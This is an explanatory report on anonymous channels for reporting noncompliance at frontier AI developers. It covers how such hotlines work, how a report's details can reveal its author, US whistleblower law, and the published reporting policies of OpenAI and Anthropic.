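# Anonymous channels for reporting noncompliance at frontier AI developers

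## How an anonymous reporting channel works

An anonymous reporting channel lets people inside an organisation report wrongdoing to it without giving their names. Banks, retailers, hospitals and universities have run such channels for decades, and researchers have studied how well they work there. Some frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now run them too. OpenAI has its Integrity Line, and Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. A California law, SB 53, has required large developers to offer a channel since January 2026.

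Anonymous reporting channels work in much the same way everywhere, and most of their design comes from other industries. How useful a channel is to an employee depends largely on who reads the report and whether that reader can identify the author.

### From the form to the closed case

An engineer who believes that her employer released a model before finishing the safety tests its own policy requires can report this through a web form or by phone. Her employer probably runs neither, since companies usually rent a third-party platform, on which an outside vendor holds the report and passes messages between the company and the reporter. If she calls, an interviewer asks for the same information as the web form and types her answers into it, according to EthicsPoint's *Frequently asked questions*, the vendor NAVEX's guide to its own platform.

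The engineer fills in a detailed form. Walmart, for example, asks on its *Report a Concern* page what happened, when and where, who was present, and what each person did or said. When the engineer submits her answers, the platform gives her a random case number and she picks a password. She can't return to her report without both. The platform has no address for her, so nobody can send her a reminder, and if she loses either one she has to file a new report and mention the old one.

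A case manager then opens the report, sorts it and passes it on. At George Washington University, a staff member confirms receipt and asks the reporter the first follow-up questions, according to the university's *Reporting and EthicsPoint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Sorting also determines who can read the report. In *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, EQS Group, the vendor whose web domain hosts OpenAI's line, describes automatic routing that lets caseworkers open only reports from the countries and categories they are responsible for. NAVEX likewise designs its system to keep a report away from the people named in it. Both safeguards depend on how the company has set up the routing and on whether it has a recipient who does not answer to the accused. If the accused is the chief executive, the board may be the only such recipient.

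The recipient is the person or body that decides whether to investigate a report, and may be a compliance team, an executive or a board committee. Some reports are not investigated. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns staff that the company might not be able to take a report further if it is too vague.

If the recipient goes ahead, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator posts questions for the engineer on the platform, and she reads and answers them there when she next logs in. NAVEX calls this an "anonymous dialogue". It can be slow, and a reporter who forgets to check the platform can stall her case without knowing it. EthicsPoint's *What to Expect During the Investigation Process* tells reporters at one employer to check for feedback or questions within 7 to 10 business days.

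Finally, the company closes the case and posts an outcome. According to *Follow Up*, another employer's EthicsPoint page, reporters can log in to see whether the investigation substantiated the report, meaning that it found the report correct in whole or in part, and investigations often take less than 30 days. "Unsubstantiated" can mean either that the report was false or that it was true but gave the investigator too little to go on.

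### Anonymous or confidential, inside or outside

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and promises to limit who else finds out. People use the two terms loosely, sometimes on the same web page. The same form can often be used for either kind of report, depending on whether the reporter enters her name.

A confidential reporter relies on the people who know her name to keep it secret, and a court may order them to disclose it. An anonymous reporter relies instead on nobody being able to work out who she is. This means the investigator cannot sit down with her to go through the documents, and the company cannot watch for retaliation against her (adverse treatment of someone because they reported a concern or helped in an investigation). If her manager correctly guesses that she made the report and dismisses her,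 she will usually have to show that the company knew or suspected she was the reporter, which is harder to prove because she hid her identity.

An employee can report anonymously to the company, to a regulator or attorney general, or to the public. An internal report goes to someone who works for the company or sits on its board. A regulator or attorney general is independent of the company and may have legal powers to demand documents, but can generally act only on matters within its jurisdiction. A public report, made through a journalist or an open letter, does not need an official to take it up, but it is the most likely to breach a confidentiality agreement, and the law protects it less readily than the others. The channels at AI developers are internal, so reports go to the organisation with the best information for guessing who wrote them.

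### How a report identifies its author

Vendors focus mostly on device and network records. NAVEX says it keeps no connection logs with internet addresses, and EQS Group says its system does not track users and that it cannot read the encrypted reports. These are the vendors' own claims, though EQS also reports outside audits and penetration tests. Even if true, they cover only the vendor's end of the connection. A company laptop or office network may record every site an employee visits. An internal short link to the reporting form runs through a company server. Attached files can carry an author's name in their properties, and a document system can list everyone who opened a file in the week before the report. NAVEX suggests that anyone uneasy about using a work computer find one elsewhere, and adds that fewer than 12% of reports come in during business hours.

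Writing style is harder to hide. People differ in their spelling, punctuation, favourite phrases and how they order an argument, and an employer can compare a report with years of each employee's emails and chat messages. Reporting by telephone helps a little because the interviewer types the report. Having a language model rewrite the report in neutral prose would also help, but the model most readily available to staff at an AI developer is their employer's own, and the employer may keep a log of the request.

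The third route is the content of the report, and no platform can do much about it. NAVEX warns reporters against openings such as "From my cube next to Jan Smith" or "In my 33 years". Those are easy to delete, but it is harder to deal with facts that belong in the report and that few people know.

Suppose the engineer works at a company with 2,000 employees. She writes that Tuesday's launch review approved a release although two of the five tests required by the safety policy had not finished. Eight people attended the review, and three of them objected to the decision. The recipient assumes that the author was in the room, and also that an objector is four times as likely to report as anyone else there. In general, if *n* people fit the report, *m* of them objected, and an objector is *k* times as likely to report as a non-objector, the probability that a given objector is the author is

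*k* / (*km* + *n* − *m*).

With *k* = 4, *n* = 8 and *m* = 3, that is 4/17, or about 24%, for each objector, compared with 6% for each of the other five. The investigator then asks three reasonable questions.

A reporter's answers to follow-up questions can together identify her. When asked how she knows that the tests had not finished, she says she saw the run logs. Four of the eight people can open those logs, including two who objected in the meeting. When asked whether anyone had raised the problem before the meeting, she says someone did in the evaluation team's chat the night before. Two of the remaining four belong to that chat, and one of them objected. When asked whether she told anyone herself before filing the report, she says she objected in the meeting, which leaves only one person who could have filed it.

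| What the recipient has read | People who fit | Objectors among them | Probability for each objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report, naming the meeting | 8 | 3 | 24% |
| The answer about the run logs | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| The answer about the chat | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| The answer about her objection | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The factor of four is a guess, but the first row does not depend on it much. Even if the recipient were certain that an objector wrote the report, the probability for each of the three would be only 33%. The assumption that the author attended the meeting is shakier. People talk after meetings, and if every attendee had told one colleague, sixteen people could have written the report instead of eight. That is some comfort to the engineer, but perhaps not much, because a manager who wants to retaliate does not need proof. At 24% each, all three objectors are under suspicion, though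 at least two of them did not write the report.

Most of the narrowing happened before the investigator asked any questions. Naming the meeting cut the number of possible reporters from 2,000 to eight, and the three answers then cut it to one.

The details that help an investigator also make it easier to work out who wrote an anonymous report. If a company made 20 releases last year, a report that "a release last year went out before the required tests had finished" might have come from any of 300 people who work on models, but the investigator would have 20 sets of records to search and no obvious place to start. If the report names the release, the investigator has only one set of records to search, but the number of possible authors falls to perhaps 60. If it also names the meeting where the decision was made, the investigator can find out who decided and whether they knew they were breaching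 the requirement, but only eight people could have written the report.

The trade-off between detail and anonymity is sharper for some kinds of evidence than for others. "The run logs will show it" gives the investigator the same evidence as "I saw it in the run logs", but doesn't reveal that the reporter has access to them. A reporter can often point to a record without explaining how she knows about it, and she can leave a question unanswered. A careful case manager can help by passing on the allegation without the details that the recipient doesn't need. These methods don't work well when the evidence is something that one person said to a few others in a room. The reporter also can't control what happens once interviews begin. If the investigator asks eight people about the same meeting, they will realise that somebody reported it.

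### Why AI developers are a harder case

A conventional hotline deals mostly with conduct that a law or a clear workplace rule forbids, such as theft, bribery or harassment. Many of the harms that worry staff at AI developers involve no such conduct. In 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. Some current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (recounted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The signatories argued that the usual whistleblower protections fall short because they mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might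 be failing to address them.

SB 53 has since narrowed this gap in California. Still, the engineer's complaint is essentially that her employer broke a voluntary promise. The company wrote the policy, can usually amend it, and decides how to interpret it. Her complaint is relatively easy to check, because a test either finished or did not. Other concerns are harder to verify. OpenAI's examples of AI safety concerns for its staff include "insufficient mitigations" for known risks, and gaps in alignment or in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). An investigator cannot determine whether a mitigation was sufficient by checking a bank record. Two competent researchers may disagree about the same test results, and then it is unclear what it would mean to substantiate the report.

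Few people can judge a technical safety concern. OpenAI tells staff that they can often best raise such concerns in ordinary discussion, because evaluating them "can be a high context endeavor". This is a fair point, but it also makes anonymous reporting harder. A compliance officer who cannot assess a claim about a model's capabilities has to ask a specialist. A single company may have only a dozen specialists on a given risk. They know one another's views, and one of them may have made the decision in the report. They are also the people most likely to have written it. Anyone in the finance department could report a padded expense claim, but only someone who understands biological-weapons evaluations could write a technically detailed report about a flawed one.

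### What American law provides by default

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, where employment is at will by default, meaning an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. A company's promise not to retaliate may not count as such a contract. Internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies. Such disclaimers are standard at American technology companies. People who report noncompliance therefore rely mainly on a mix of statutes for protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* cites state anti-retaliation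 laws and, at listed companies, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill specifically for AI staff in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI wrote in January 2026.

Most large American companies have an anonymous reporting channel because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The rule that implements the Act, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, requires the audit committee of every listed company (the board committee that oversees the accounts and the auditors) to have procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the rule in 2003. Its *Standards Relating to Listed Company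 Audit Committees* directed the exchanges to refuse to list companies that do not comply.

But the duty covers only accounting and auditing, so an unfinished safety test falls outside it. It is also mostly a duty to have a procedure. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the Act nor the rules specify what a committee must do with a complaint it receives.

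The rule has applied to Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for years, and it began to apply to two formerly private developers when they went public in 2026. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). For the first 90 days after a company goes public, only one member of its audit committee has to meet the full test of independence from the company, and a minority may fall short of it for a year.

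Listed companies are also subject to Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation, which matters more to the engineer. The ban may protect employees whose disclosures concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A company that told investors it had completed its safety tests when it had not might have committed one of these violations, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

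The other federal statute that people tend to cite is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewards people whose information leads to penalties for securities violations and forbids retaliation against them. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers, the Supreme Court held 9–0 on 21 February 2018 that this protection does not extend to someone who has not reported a securities violation to the SEC (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The Court reasoned that the Act defines a whistleblower as an individual who provides information about a violation "to the Commission" (SCOTUSblog, *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*). An employee who uses only the company's hotline does not meet that definition, even if the company then retaliates.

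The ruling did not change the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes that the Act protects internal reports of securities violations, but that Paul Somers could not use it because he had not complained to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days of losing his job.

According to research by Kohn and colleagues, more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. AIWI cites this figure to suggest that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation, but it is weak evidence for that because most people who report anything report it internally first. The Supreme Court noted that 80% of those who received SEC awards had done so. If nearly all reporters start inside the company, nearly all retaliation cases will involve internal reporters, even if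 reporting internally is no riskier than other routes.

If the engineer reports the unfinished tests only through her employer's channel, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect her. Sarbanes-Oxley protects her only if her employer is a listed company, she can connect the tests to something like securities fraud, and she files her retaliation complaint in time. Unless a state law covers her kind of concern, her main protection is that nobody finds out which of the eight made the report.

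## OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI's Integrity Line takes written and spoken reports at any hour and lets people withhold their names. OpenAI (2026) says the line began in April 2024, but it had earlier told senators that the line began in March, according to a letter to the company from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024).

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy determines what happens to a report to the Integrity Line. The company published a three-page version in October 2024 and a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. The newer version promises quicker replies to people who report misconduct. Concerns about the safety of AI models go through a separate review, which OpenAI tells staff is not a formal investigation.

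### How the policy became public

The line was only weeks old when OpenAI's exit agreements became a public scandal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the company's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024. In May he confirmed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although this meant giving up equity that was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Vox then reported that the agreements barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life and from mentioning that the agreements existed. Chief executive Sam Altman promised that nobody would lose vested equity. The company released former staff from the terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

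On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should try this process before going public once a company had one, but wanted staff to remain free to go to the public directly until then.

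OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline met only part of the request. Reports went to the company, which decided whether directors saw them, and not to a regulator or an independent body. Staff also had no easy way to verify that the hotline was anonymous. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, but this is weak evidence that they distrusted the hotline, since signing a public letter exposes someone far more than filing an internal report.

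In July the dispute reached federal regulators. A letter dated 1 July, on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, told the chair of the SEC that they had filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Warren and Trahan quote four allegations from the letter:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
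- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements broke securities rules.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

If the allegation about consent was correct, an employee who followed her contract had to tell the company before approaching a regulator, so an internal line would have been her only private option. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

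On 22 July, five senators asked OpenAI how staff could raise safety and cybersecurity concerns and what happened after they did. In their letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels, and asked whether the company had such channels itself and to whom those channels reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that employees had ways to raise concerns and that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

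In the next letters, members of Congress asked OpenAI for evidence. Grassley (2024) requested copies of the revised agreements and asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had requested documents in July but had not received them by the start of August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). On 8 August, Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, how the cases had ended and whether the company had penalised anyone who made a report.

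Outsiders would need those figures to judge the line, but OpenAI had still not committed to publishing anything like them when Transformer wrote about it in late 2025. The company did publish the policy in October 2024. According to AIWI, OpenAI said that it "has long had" the policy, so publication may not have changed anything for staff who already knew the rules. But it let outsiders compare those rules with the company's public statements, which no other frontier developer had yet allowed.

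### What the 2024 policy offered

OpenAI's October 2024 policy covered officers, employees and "extended workers". They could take a concern to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The legal team ran an email address for concerns and answered questions about the policy. Transformer saw a conflict of interest in this, because the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf if a complaint became a dispute. OpenAI did not specify who opened Integrity Line reports, and referred only to "dedicated functions" for intake and investigation.

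OpenAI gave anonymous reporters one clear protection by prohibiting its personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the line anonymously. The rule was broad enough to cover attempts to identify a reporter from network logs, writing style or guesses about who had attended a meeting. But OpenAI set no specific penalty for breaking it, and an investigator could still unintentionally identify a reporter from the reporter's answers.

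OpenAI routed reports according to whether they alleged misconduct or objected to a decision. The dedicated functions investigated alleged violations of law, regulation or the employee handbook, and sent "certain categories", which OpenAI did not list, directly to the board's Audit Committee. Objections to business or policy decisions, including the "research and product roadmap or launches", went to the team responsible for the subject. A researcher's complaint that a launch was premature might therefore have gone to the people running the launch.

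What the engineer reported would probably have counted as misconduct in 2024, since OpenAI's examples of reportable concerns included violations of its policies on safe AI development and testing. But she might not have heard the result, because the policy offered feedback only to people who gave their names, and only case by case.

In July 2025, OpenAI described this system in more detail in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. OpenAI said its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. It also said it had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. It gave the same answers in a second survey that November (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

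These are OpenAI's own answers, and they are not entirely consistent. Another question in the same survey was about how the function obtained technical expertise. OpenAI selected only the authority to consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. It did not select a budget for outside AI experts without management approval. OpenAI may have read the two questions differently, or the function may be free to choose outside experts but not to pay them. OpenAI also claimed to protect external disclosures fully, in answer to a question that mentioned journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, but its accompanying note quoted only the policy's protection for reports to government agencies.

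### Misconduct and AI safety concerns in the 2026 policy

OpenAI's January 2026 policy puts the Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line. Compliance tracks each concern, brings in experts and tells the reporter as much about the outcome as it thinks appropriate. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, among other places, and "Security Legal" is one of the teams that may investigate it.

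OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns the report to an investigation team, and may notify the Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome, including any discipline, with "the appropriate manager". The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances, though the investigation may continue after that.

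A separate category, AI Safety Concerns, covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can escalate one to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject experts then assess whether the right people are making, or have made, the relevant decision with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that already has "appropriate stakeholder involvement", or they may escalate it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

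OpenAI said in May 2024 that its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before release, a description that Warren and Trahan quote. If the group still does this, a concern about a launch may go to a group that has already advised on it. The group would understand the issue quickly, but it might be reluctant to conclude that its own advice was wrong.

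The boundary between the two categories is unclear in the case that matters most to the engineer. OpenAI counts "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it also lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, as an example of an AI Safety Concern. If someone deliberately waived two tests that the framework required, the engineer's report fits both categories, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them. If someone merely lost track of the tests, the report looks like an AI Safety Concern, unless the lapse also broke a law such as SB 53.

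The word "intentional" is new in the 2026 policy. OpenAI's 2024 example was a violation of company policies on AI safety, with no condition about intent, and the 2026 policy sets no such condition for breaches of its other policies. The engineer can see from the run logs that the tests did not finish, but she probably can't see why, so somebody else will have to decide which procedure applies to her report.

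The new policy is clearer than the old one about reports to outsiders. Staff may go to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or Congress without telling OpenAI first, whereas the SEC complaint alleged that they had needed the company's consent. But OpenAI lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, so a colleague could use the Integrity Line to report someone who had taken a safety concern to a journalist.

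### Whether OpenAI may look for the author

OpenAI's 2026 policy omits the 2024 ban on seeking out anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI tells staff that it has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. The company may ask to meet the reporter, who can decline.

This is a weaker assurance. The ban applied to people who might try to identify a reporter, whatever method they used. The statement about metadata covers only one method, the one the outside platform already does most to block. An OpenAI manager who used the details of the engineer's report to narrow its possible authors to eight people would not need metadata.

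OpenAI may have kept the ban in an internal document. OpenAI also forbids retaliation, which it defines as adverse action against someone for using the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. This definition would cover dismissing the engineer after identifying her, but it less clearly covers identifying her and taking no visible action.

OpenAI makes a firmer promise to staff in the European Union that it will not disclose a reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone except authorised personnel without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it. The terms are looser in some other countries. In South Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates, it may have to disclose a reporter's identity to the authorities in an official investigation.

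The policy does not seem to have changed in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's announcement still had its January date in July, although OpenAI could have replaced the linked policy without changing that date. The policy's table of contents lists a revision history on page 9, but page 9 of the published version doesn't have one.

### Two reports through the same line

Suppose two OpenAI employees use the Integrity Line anonymously on 2 March 2026. An analyst reports that a director charged a $9,000 family holiday to the company as a client visit. A researcher reports that a model due for release on 12 March has a weak filter against requests for help making dangerous pathogens. The filter misses 1% of plainly worded requests, but 10% when the user rewords them a few times. She believes the launch team has seen only the 1% figure.

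Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the two reports would go to the same team and then diverge.

| | Fraud report | Launch report |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
| Acknowledgement | By Wednesday 4 March (a target) | No deadline |
| Conflict-of-interest check | Before assignment | Not specified |
| Who examines it | An investigation team | Compliance and subject experts |
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? |
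| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Not specified |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| News for the reporter | An update by Wednesday 1 April | A message when the review ends |

The analyst's case is straightforward to investigate. The investigator compares the receipts with the director's calendar, perhaps interviews the client, and finds that the visit never happened. The director's manager may have a say in the punishment, but the investigator has still established the facts.

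The researcher's case could also go well. If the launch team hadn't seen the 10% figure, the decision lacked important information, which is what the review is meant to detect. Compliance could pass the figure to the Safety Advisory Group within a day, and the company could delay the release or fix the filter without an investigator having to prove wrongdoing.

Suppose the launch team had seen the 10% figure and decided to go ahead. This is arguably worse, because the team knew about the weakness. But the review could end sooner, because the right people had made the decision with the information they needed. The experts might still think 10% is too high and escalate the concern, but the policy does not require them to judge whether the safeguard was adequate.

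The review could also finish too late, because the release is ten days away, the review has no deadline, and the policy doesn't give Compliance the power to hold a launch. Even the 30-day limit for misconduct reports would be too long. Ten days is a realistic timeframe. In 2024 an OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, according to Press Herald, though OpenAI denied cutting corners.

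The researcher might get a formal investigation if she instead wrote that the launch lead deliberately left the reworded requests out of the results, in breach of a safety policy, because her report would then allege misconduct. She would need to reasonably believe this, since OpenAI does not protect reports that the author knows to be false. A careful researcher who reports only the numbers may therefore get a less formal procedure than a colleague who is quicker to allege bad intent.

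### Whether safety concerns should have a separate procedure

OpenAI tells staff that it treats safety concerns differently because people need a lot of context to evaluate them and colleagues can disagree about them in good faith. Both reasons apply to the filter. Whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable depends on what other safeguards would keep the user from obtaining a pathogen, how much the answers would help, and how other models perform. Treating every launch dispute as possible misconduct might also make people less willing to admit uncertainty in launch meetings, which would be bad for safety.

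A formal investigation determines whether someone broke a rule and what discipline should follow, but the researcher mostly wants the company to fix the filter before 12 March. The Safety Advisory Group or a board committee is more likely to get the filter fixed by then than an investigator who finishes in April.

The obvious objection is that the most serious concerns get the weaker procedure. A report of a padded expense claim that costs OpenAI $9,000 gets a target for acknowledgement, a conflict check, a search for evidence and a deadline for an update. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could kill a great many people, but Compliance decides how long to spend reviewing a report about its launch and what methods to use.

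OpenAI's reasons explain some of these differences better than others. The need for context is a good reason to bring in experts, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI doesn't promise to check them for conflicts of interest first. That check seems more important here, because the few people who understand pathogen filters may include those who approved this one. Good-faith disagreement is a good reason not to promise the researcher that she will get her way, but it doesn't explain the lack of a deadline, since experts can disagree within a week as easily as within three months.

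Many safety reports also raise factual questions, such as whether the filter missed 10% of reworded requests and whether the launch team had seen the result. OpenAI could put those questions through an ordinary formal investigation and leave the experts to decide whether 10% was acceptable. The policy does not rule this out, but it gives employees no assurance that OpenAI will do it.

### AIWI's evaluation

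AIWI produced the most detailed outside assessment of the policy. It compared the 2024 text with the EU Whistleblowing Directive, Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems, and OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. The assessment's reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business-ethics professor who convenes the group behind the international standard on whistleblowing systems; a San Francisco employment lawyer; staff of whistleblower-support organisations; and Ashley Gjøvik, who faced retaliation at Apple after reporting concerns internally.

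AIWI found seven priority problems that it thought likely to deter well-informed staff from using the internal system for safety concerns. It sent its findings to OpenAI and published them in January 2026 alongside a preliminary assessment of the new policy.

| AIWI's criticism of the 2024 policy | What the 2026 policy changed, in AIWI's view |
|---|---|
| The legal team, whose duty is to the company, controlled the process | Compliance now coordinates it, but its independence from Legal is unclear |
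| No independent governance or board-level accountability | No governance details that would demonstrate independence |
| No performance indicators or public reporting | Nothing added |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Deadlines for acknowledgements and updates |
| Doubtful legal force of the promised protections | Still no binding language |
| Unclear scope, and unclear what triggers an independent investigation | A separate category for AI safety, with examples |
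| No documented framework for confidentiality | A consent rule, but only for the EU |

AIWI judged that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the resulting whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the eight recommendations OpenAI met only in part. AIWI says two of the three critical improvements, the larger role for Compliance and the category for AI safety, partly address its concerns. How much AIWI influenced the changes is also uncertain, because OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings.

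AIWI may have been generous in counting the third critical improvement, the deadlines, as a direct answer to its complaint that reporters heard nothing back. OpenAI states deadlines only for misconduct. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up and say when the review has ended. The new category has a similar drawback. AIWI had complained that staff could not tell what triggered an independent investigation, and the new category makes clear that escalating a safety concern does not trigger one.

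AIWI also lists several remaining gaps in the 2026 policy, including one on independence. The policy does not explain how far Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and the executives, or provide a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management without approval, but that answer described the system before the revision, and the published policy does not commit the company to it. The investigator must also agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". If the analyst's report had accused Altman, that would presumably be the board, but the policy does not specify this.

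The policy also gives the researcher no way to appeal to a second reviewer or directly to the Safety and Security Committee if Compliance tells her that the right people approved the filter. She could file another report, but it would go to Compliance again. She could also write to a director, though probably not anonymously, or go to a regulator. OpenAI could easily add a right to send one appeal straight to the committee for concerns that the board would want to hear about.

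OpenAI forbids retaliation, but AIWI found nothing in the policy that makes this promise legally binding beyond what statutes already require, or that warns staff it may be voluntary. The policy also gives no assurance that OpenAI won't claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. If the researcher lost her job and sued, the company might be able to withhold records showing who had identified her and when. AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern.

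AIWI assessed OpenAI's written policy and acknowledges that the company may do more in practice than the policy promises. It also warns against concluding that OpenAI's system is worse than its rivals', because most of them had not published their policies.

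## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic lets its staff report anonymously that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This channel is much narrower than OpenAI's Integrity Line, which takes reports about anything from expense fraud to a weak safety filter. But Anthropic promises to investigate every reported breach, intentional or not, while OpenAI counts a breach of its safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional.

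By default, a report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. The RSO knows the policy well but also approves the releases that a reporter may object to. Staff could already bypass the RSO in 2024, and Anthropic gave them more recipients to choose from in February 2026. However, the RSP doesn't guarantee a recipient from outside management. In the same month, Anthropic rewrote the RSP so that fewer dangerous decisions would count as breaches.

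### What a breach can look like

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to assessing catastrophic risks from its models and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy is voluntary, and the board can change it.

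Anthropic has admitted to breaches before. The RSP had required evaluations every three months, but in October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished the most recent ones three days late, according to its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the delay had let its teams do better work, and it extended the interval to six months.

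An employee who reported the late evaluations would have been right, and an investigator could have confirmed it by checking the dates. But the report would have done little for safety. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that.

The same review found three other shortfalls, which are harder to assess. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Evaluations in one area were not designed to show, as the policy required, that the model was a safe distance below a danger threshold. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy testing tasks named in the policy without amending the policy. It described this as a possible breach because the policy's wording was ambiguous.

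The missing techniques could matter much more than the three-day delay. A model that isn't allowed to reason step by step may fail a test it could otherwise pass, and the company may then wrongly conclude that the model is safe to release. Anthropic thought the risk of greatly underestimating the model's abilities was low. An employee who disagreed would have had to persuade someone that the evaluations were poor enough to breach the policy, and the RSO decides how to interpret the policy.

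Anthropic found these four problems in its own review, so they aren't evidence that the reporting channel works.

### How the commitment changed

In its first RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised a policy for reporting noncompliance that would allow anonymous feedback. It tied this promise to reaching ASL-3, the level of safeguards it planned for more dangerous models, but introduced the channel before then. Co-founder Sam McCandlish mentioned an anonymous reporting line in 2024 in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, and Anthropic's models were still at the lower ASL-2 level in May 2025.

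Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, let staff "anonymously notify" the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) of possible noncompliance. It also committed Anthropic to a separate reporting policy that would protect reporters from retaliation and set out how reports about the RSO's conduct could reach one or more directors. The arrangement probably dates from version 2.0 (October 2024), since the published summaries of versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to it.

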